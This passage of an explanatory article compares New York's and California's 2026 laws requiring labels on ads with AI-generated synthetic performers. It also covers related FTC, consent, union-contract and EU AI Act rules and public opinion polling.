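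The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. But the law doesn't define a violation, as the law firm behind Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* points out. Suppose a company runs 200 unlabelled versions of an ad and has never broken the law before. If the whole campaign is one violation, it owes $1,000. If each version is a violation, it owes

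1,000 + 199 × 5,000 = $996,000.

If every showing counts, a million showings would cost about $5 billion, which no court seems likely to impose. The first two readings are both plausible, but the second would cost almost a thousand times as much as the first.

The law also doesn't define "conspicuously". Mondaq's *New York State of Mind* suggests that courts and regulators might borrow from the disclosure standards for paid influencers. The small print on the Guess ad in *Vogue* would be a poor model, because it was easy to miss and a reader who found it might not have understood that the woman didn't exist.

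The law doesn't say who enforces it either. McDermott's *New York’s synthetic performer disclosure law* says the state's attorney general is the likely enforcer, since consumers have no express right to sue. Croke Fairchild, writing after the law took effect, could also only predict who would enforce it. According to National Law Review, consumers may still try to use a violation to support a claim under § 349, New York's general law against deceptive practices.

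### California's SB 1050

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's version, Senate Bill 1050, on 16 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1050* (2026), sets no start date. Most California bills take effect on 1 January of the year after the governor signs them, which for this bill would be 1 January 2027.

| | New York, § 396-b | California, SB 1050 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Generative AI or a software algorithm | Generative AI |
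| Role in the ad | Any | Prominent |
| Audio ads | Exempt | Covered |
| Advertiser's knowledge | Actual knowledge required | No requirement in the text |
| Wording of the label | Left open | Similar to one of two set phrases |
| Civil penalty | $1,000, then $5,000 | Up to $2,500 per violation |
| Who can sue | Probably the attorney general | Public prosecutors and some injured consumers |

The law covers a video or audio advertisement only if an AI-generated performer appears in it "prominently", so Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs new law to protect workers* (2026) is too broad in describing it as covering "any video or audio advertisement" with such performers. A performer appears prominently by demonstrating or illustrating the product in the foreground, by delivering the narration or sales message, or by illustrating or reacting to that message. The last criterion is surprisingly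 wide, since an AI-generated crowd that cheers when an actor opens a can of cola is arguably reacting to the message, even at the back of the shot.

It is unclear whether California's law covers still pictures. Its definition of an ad includes audio, video and any "other representation disseminated in any manner", but its definition of an advertising medium refers to audio and audiovisual ads. The Guess ad appeared before either California's or New York's law existed. New York's law would cover a similar magazine ad today, but an advertiser could argue that California's would not.

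California defines a clear and conspicuous disclosure as one that is difficult to miss and that a reasonable consumer would notice, read and comprehend. Its two model phrases are "this performance features a synthetic performer" and "no human performer is depicted". The first is safer, because the second would be false in an ad where a real actor talks to an AI-generated one.

A violation counts as false advertising under existing California law. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1050 (Ashby)* (2026) explains that public prosecutors can seek civil penalties, while injured individuals can ask a court to stop the ad and order their money returned, but can't claim damages. Broadcasters and platforms must act only after someone serves them with a court order against the ad.

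### Six hard cases

The table assumes that the advertiser knows about the AI and that the performer is prominent enough for California's law.

| Case | Label needed in New York? | Label needed in California? |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written headline | No | No |
| AI-made hand wearing a watch, in a video | Unclear | Probably |
| Cartoon mascot | Probably not | Only if it has a realistic AI voice |
| Celebrity's digital replica | No | No |
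| Invented AI voice on radio | No | Yes |
| The same voice over a video | Unclear | Yes |

Neither law requires a label for an AI-written headline, since a headline contains no performer. Under both laws, a company could use AI for every word of an ad and all the scenery without a label.

A synthetic hand modeling a watch is harder to classify. Hand models earn fees for this work, so a court could call the hand a human performer, but a viewer looking at a wrist may not think of it as a performance. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1050 (Ashby)* (2026) records that opponents of the bill raised almost the same case when they asked for an exemption for illustrative uses, such as a synthetic hand "faithfully modeling the advertised product". Lawmakers accepted the same opponents' request to exempt accessibility features, but the final law has no exemption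 for illustrative uses. A hand that displays a watch in the foreground also fits the definition of "prominently", so a California advertiser would be wise to label it.

A cartoon bear doesn't give the impression of a human performer, but California treats a realistic AI voice as a synthetic performer by itself. An ad there needs a label if the bear reads the sales message in a human-sounding AI voice, but not if a voice actor reads it.

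Because a celebrity is recognisable, neither law covers a celebrity's replica, even if the celebrity never agreed to the ad. LeBron James's complaint against PlayVision therefore falls under the laws on consent.

New York's exemption for audio ads covers the radio ad but not the video. An advertiser could still argue that the video needs no label, because the definition of a synthetic performer requires a visual or audiovisual performance and an unseen narrator is only heard. The attorney general could reply that the voice and the pictures together make an audiovisual performance. The advertiser's reading seems more natural, but relying on it would be risky. The question doesn't arise in California, where the law expressly includes off-camera narration.

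### The case for the laws

SAG-AFTRA, the performers' union, was the biggest supporter of New York's law and sponsored California's. It told California's lawmakers that "people deserve to know who is selling to them". It also argued that disclosure would give advertisers and consumers a clear choice about replacing human performers.

SB 1050 expressly leaves advertisers free to create and distribute synthetic content, so a company can replace its whole cast as long as it labels the result. The bill's supporters sometimes overstate its effect. Senator Angelique Ashby, who wrote it, praised it for "disallowing AI to replace real people".

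The law can protect actors' jobs only if the label makes AI-generated people less attractive to advertisers. This could happen, since labels lowered trust in most of the experiments on disclosure. But the goals of informing consumers and protecting jobs are in some tension, because if viewers read the label and don't mind, the law will have informed them without helping actors.

In its official justification, New York warned that synthetic performers and manipulated media "contribute to a false news narrative", according to MSK, a law firm. This is an odd reason to regulate advertisements, because it concerns fake news footage and has little to do with an AI-generated woman advertising a cream.

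### The advertisers' objections

The American Association of Advertising Agencies (4As) objected to New York's bill in *NY Legislature Passes the Nation's First Synthetic Performer Disclosure Bill*, predicting "compliance uncertainty" and burdens on brands and their agencies. The prediction of uncertainty was fair, given how much the final text leaves undefined. In California, the 4As, the American Advertising Federation and the Association of National Advertisers opposed SB 1050 outright. A coalition led by TechNet, a technology trade group, opposed it unless lawmakers amended it.

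The coalition mainly objected that advertisers would have to label ads that deceive nobody. TechNet's *Floor Alert* (2026) proposed requiring a label only where a synthetic performer was likely to deceive a reasonable consumer about a material claim or characteristic of the product. This test is narrower than the IAB's similar materiality test, which also counts deception about identity. Under TechNet's version, the skincare company would need a label for "My skin felt softer within a week" but probably not for "Now in a larger jar."

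California already prohibits misleading claims about products, so a labelling law limited to such claims would add little. It would also leave viewers uninformed whenever a synthetic performer says nothing false about the product, which is the situation SB 1050 was meant to change. In *California’s Senate Bill 1050 takes a narrower approach*, the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank that might have been expected to side with business, says the bill identifies one kind of omission and brings it within existing standards without redefining deception.

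Pennsylvania's legislators have taken an approach closer to the industry's. According to MediaPost's *Pennsylvania Passes Bill Requiring Disclosure Of Misleading AI In Ads* (2026), the bill they passed in October would require disclosure when AI-made material misleads consumers about the "nature, origin or authenticity" of the goods or services. The bill might therefore require a label on an AI-made photograph of a dress, even with no person in the picture, but not on a bank ad showing an invented customer.

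TechNet also objected to covering radio and podcasts, arguing that a spoken label uses up airtime and that concern about synthetic performers is weakest in audio. Even a short label does take up a noticeable part of a 15-second spot. The claim about concern is doubtful, since listeners in the experiments by Lavan and colleagues failed to recognize 41% of the invented AI voices as AI.

TechNet wanted only the attorney general to be able to sue, and only after giving the advertiser 30 days to correct the ad. That would help a small business that made an honest mistake. But many campaigns last less than 30 days, so a less honest advertiser could finish running an unlabelled ad before the deadline and avoid any penalty. The coalition also told the Assembly committee that penalties could accumulate each time an online ad was shown. It proposed a cap of $25,000, equal to ten violations at the maximum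 rate, which would be a minor expense for an advertiser with a budget in the millions.

TechNet's fear of private lawsuits may be exaggerated. The Assembly committee expected public prosecutors to bring nearly all the cases, because private plaintiffs can sue only if they lost money through the violation.

### Free speech and federal pressure

The advertising industry also argued that California's law "places severe burdens on ordinary commercial speech", according to MediaPost's *Newsom Signs Law Requiring Disclosure Of AI-Generated Performers In Ads* (2026). The First Amendment protects advertising, though less strongly than political speech. It limits the government's power to require speech as well as to suppress it.

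The Senate Judiciary Committee thought SB 1050 would probably survive a challenge. It relied on *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case that generally lets states require advertisers to include "purely factual and uncontroversial information" that reduces the risk of deceiving consumers. "This performance features a synthetic performer" is factual. The legislature wrote the same reasoning into the law's opening findings, although courts don't have to accept a legislature's description of its law.

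The difficult cases are ads that deceive nobody about anything that matters to the purchase. The committee suggested that consumers may want to know whether a company hires human actors. In New York, at least, that interest might not be enough by itself to justify a disclosure requirement. In 1996 the federal appeals court that covers New York blocked a Vermont law requiring labels on milk from cows treated with a growth hormone. It held that consumer curiosity alone could not justify compelling even an accurate statement. A state defending a synthetic-performer law would therefore do better to emphasise deception. Evidence that viewers mistake AI-generated people for real customers would be more useful to it than the 62% in Gallup's survey.

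Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025) reports that Judge John Mendez struck down a California law on deceptive AI-made election content in August 2025. He found that it both censored and compelled speech. The law allowed parody only with a label, which can ruin a joke. AEI's *Babylon Bee 1, California 0* explains that the court applied strict scrutiny, which requires a law to be the least restrictive way of achieving a compelling aim. A label requirement for shampoo ads would normally face a much easier test, so the ruling is a weak guide to how a court would treat SB 1050.

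Just after Hochul signed New York's law, President Donald Trump signed an executive order pressing states over their AI laws, according to Huamani. Advertisers still have to comply with § 396-b for now, because only the state legislature can repeal it, and only an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling can override it.

### Testimonials that nobody gave

Since October 2024, a Federal Trade Commission rule has prohibited businesses across the US from creating testimonials that misrepresent, explicitly or by implication, whether the speaker exists or has used the product. Labeling an ad as AI-generated doesn't make a false testimonial lawful. A business that knowingly breaks the rule can face a civil penalty of more than $50,000 per violation.

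This is a bigger risk for the skincare company than New York's $1,000 penalty, because the invented woman's line about softer skin would break the rule on both counts if viewers took her for a customer. A clear label might stop viewers from taking the line as a real customer's experience, but the company would still need evidence that the cream softens skin within a week.

### Consent for digital replicas

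The main protection for a real person is consent. *Digital Replicas, Synthetic Performers, and Advertising Law* (Protzmann, 2026) makes the same distinction between replicas and synthetic performers as the two state laws. Both states restrict who can make a replica.

New York's Fashion Workers Act requires anyone working with a model to get the model's express written approval before creating or using an AI replica of them, according to Kilpatrick Townsend's *New York Governor Signs Bill Requiring Disclosure of AI-Generated Performers in Advertising* (2025). Governor Hochul signed a companion law that strengthens the requirement to get consent from heirs or executors when the person is dead.

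California already let people sue anyone who knowingly used their name, voice or likeness in advertising without permission. Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation End of Session Check-In* reports that SB 1111, also signed this year, expressly adds digital replicas. A 2024 law restricts contracts that hand over replica rights without properly describing the intended uses. That restriction matters for new models, who may sign almost any contract to get a first job.

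These laws protect the person being copied more than they protect the viewer. A celebrity who consents can appear in an ad she never filmed, and neither state's synthetic-performer law requires the advertiser to disclose that she didn't film it.

California also considered a special label for AI-made doctors. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1146* describes a bill that covered both replicas and synthetic performers in health-related ads. Britons accepted AI-generated actors least when they were used for health claims. The bill stalled in committee on 13 August, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1146* (2026), but ads with an AI-generated doctor will still need the general label required by SB 1050.

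### Union contracts

SAG-AFTRA can also get employers to agree to terms that lawmakers haven't imposed. Its 2025 commercials contract, which covers ads made with union performers, requires consent and payment for digital replicas. The contract binds only advertisers that have signed it, and an advertiser that generates its whole cast with AI may not employ any union performers.

The union's 2026 agreement with film and television studios is stricter about invented performers than either state's law. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the agreement bars them unless they bring "significant additional value" to a production. Producers must first notify the union and bargain with it, and the union can go to arbitration if the two sides don't agree. The agreement doesn't apply to commercials, but it comes much closer than a label to addressing the complaint that AI takes actors' work.

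### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act almost reverses New York's approach. Article 50 requires a business that uses AI to make a "deep fake" to disclose that the content is artificial. The Act defines a deep fake as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble existing persons, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. A celebrity's replica clearly fits this definition, even if the celebrity consented to it. It is less clear whether an ad with an invented woman does, because she may not resemble any existing person, although the shop or street behind her might resemble a real place. The maximum fine is €15 million or, for larger companies, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

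Article 50 also requires the makers of AI generators to mark their output in a form that software can detect. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for both this duty and the advertiser's duty to disclose deep fakes. When the European Commission proposed the amendment that became law in 2026, it asked to delay only the marking duty, and only for generators already on the market.

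### How the law compares with public opinion

An advertiser can obey New York's law and still do what most adults object to, because 62% of adults in Gallup's survey rejected AI-generated people or voices even with disclosure.

In the same survey, 72% of adults wanted industry standards and regulations for disclosure, so at least 34% want such rules and also reject AI-generated people or voices that businesses disclose. These views are consistent, because someone can prefer that businesses not use AI-generated people but still want to know when they do.

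The law and the survey question also cover different things. Gallup asked about people and voices together, but New York exempts audio ads. Gallup's wording could include a replica of a real person, but New York's law does not count a recognisable replica as a synthetic performer. California is closer to Gallup's question because it covers voices, though it also excludes replicas.

Gallup finished interviewing on 11 May, 29 days before New York's law took effect, so few respondents can have seen the kind of label the law now requires. Regular labels might make AI-generated people seem more normal, or they might annoy viewers more by showing how common such people are.

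Comparing New Yorkers with other Americans in the next survey wouldn't easily settle this. New York has about 6% of US adults, so a sample like the one in May would include roughly 200 New Yorkers, and their results would have a margin of error of about 10 points. National advertisers may also put the same label on their ads in every state, which would leave no comparison group that sees the ads without labels.
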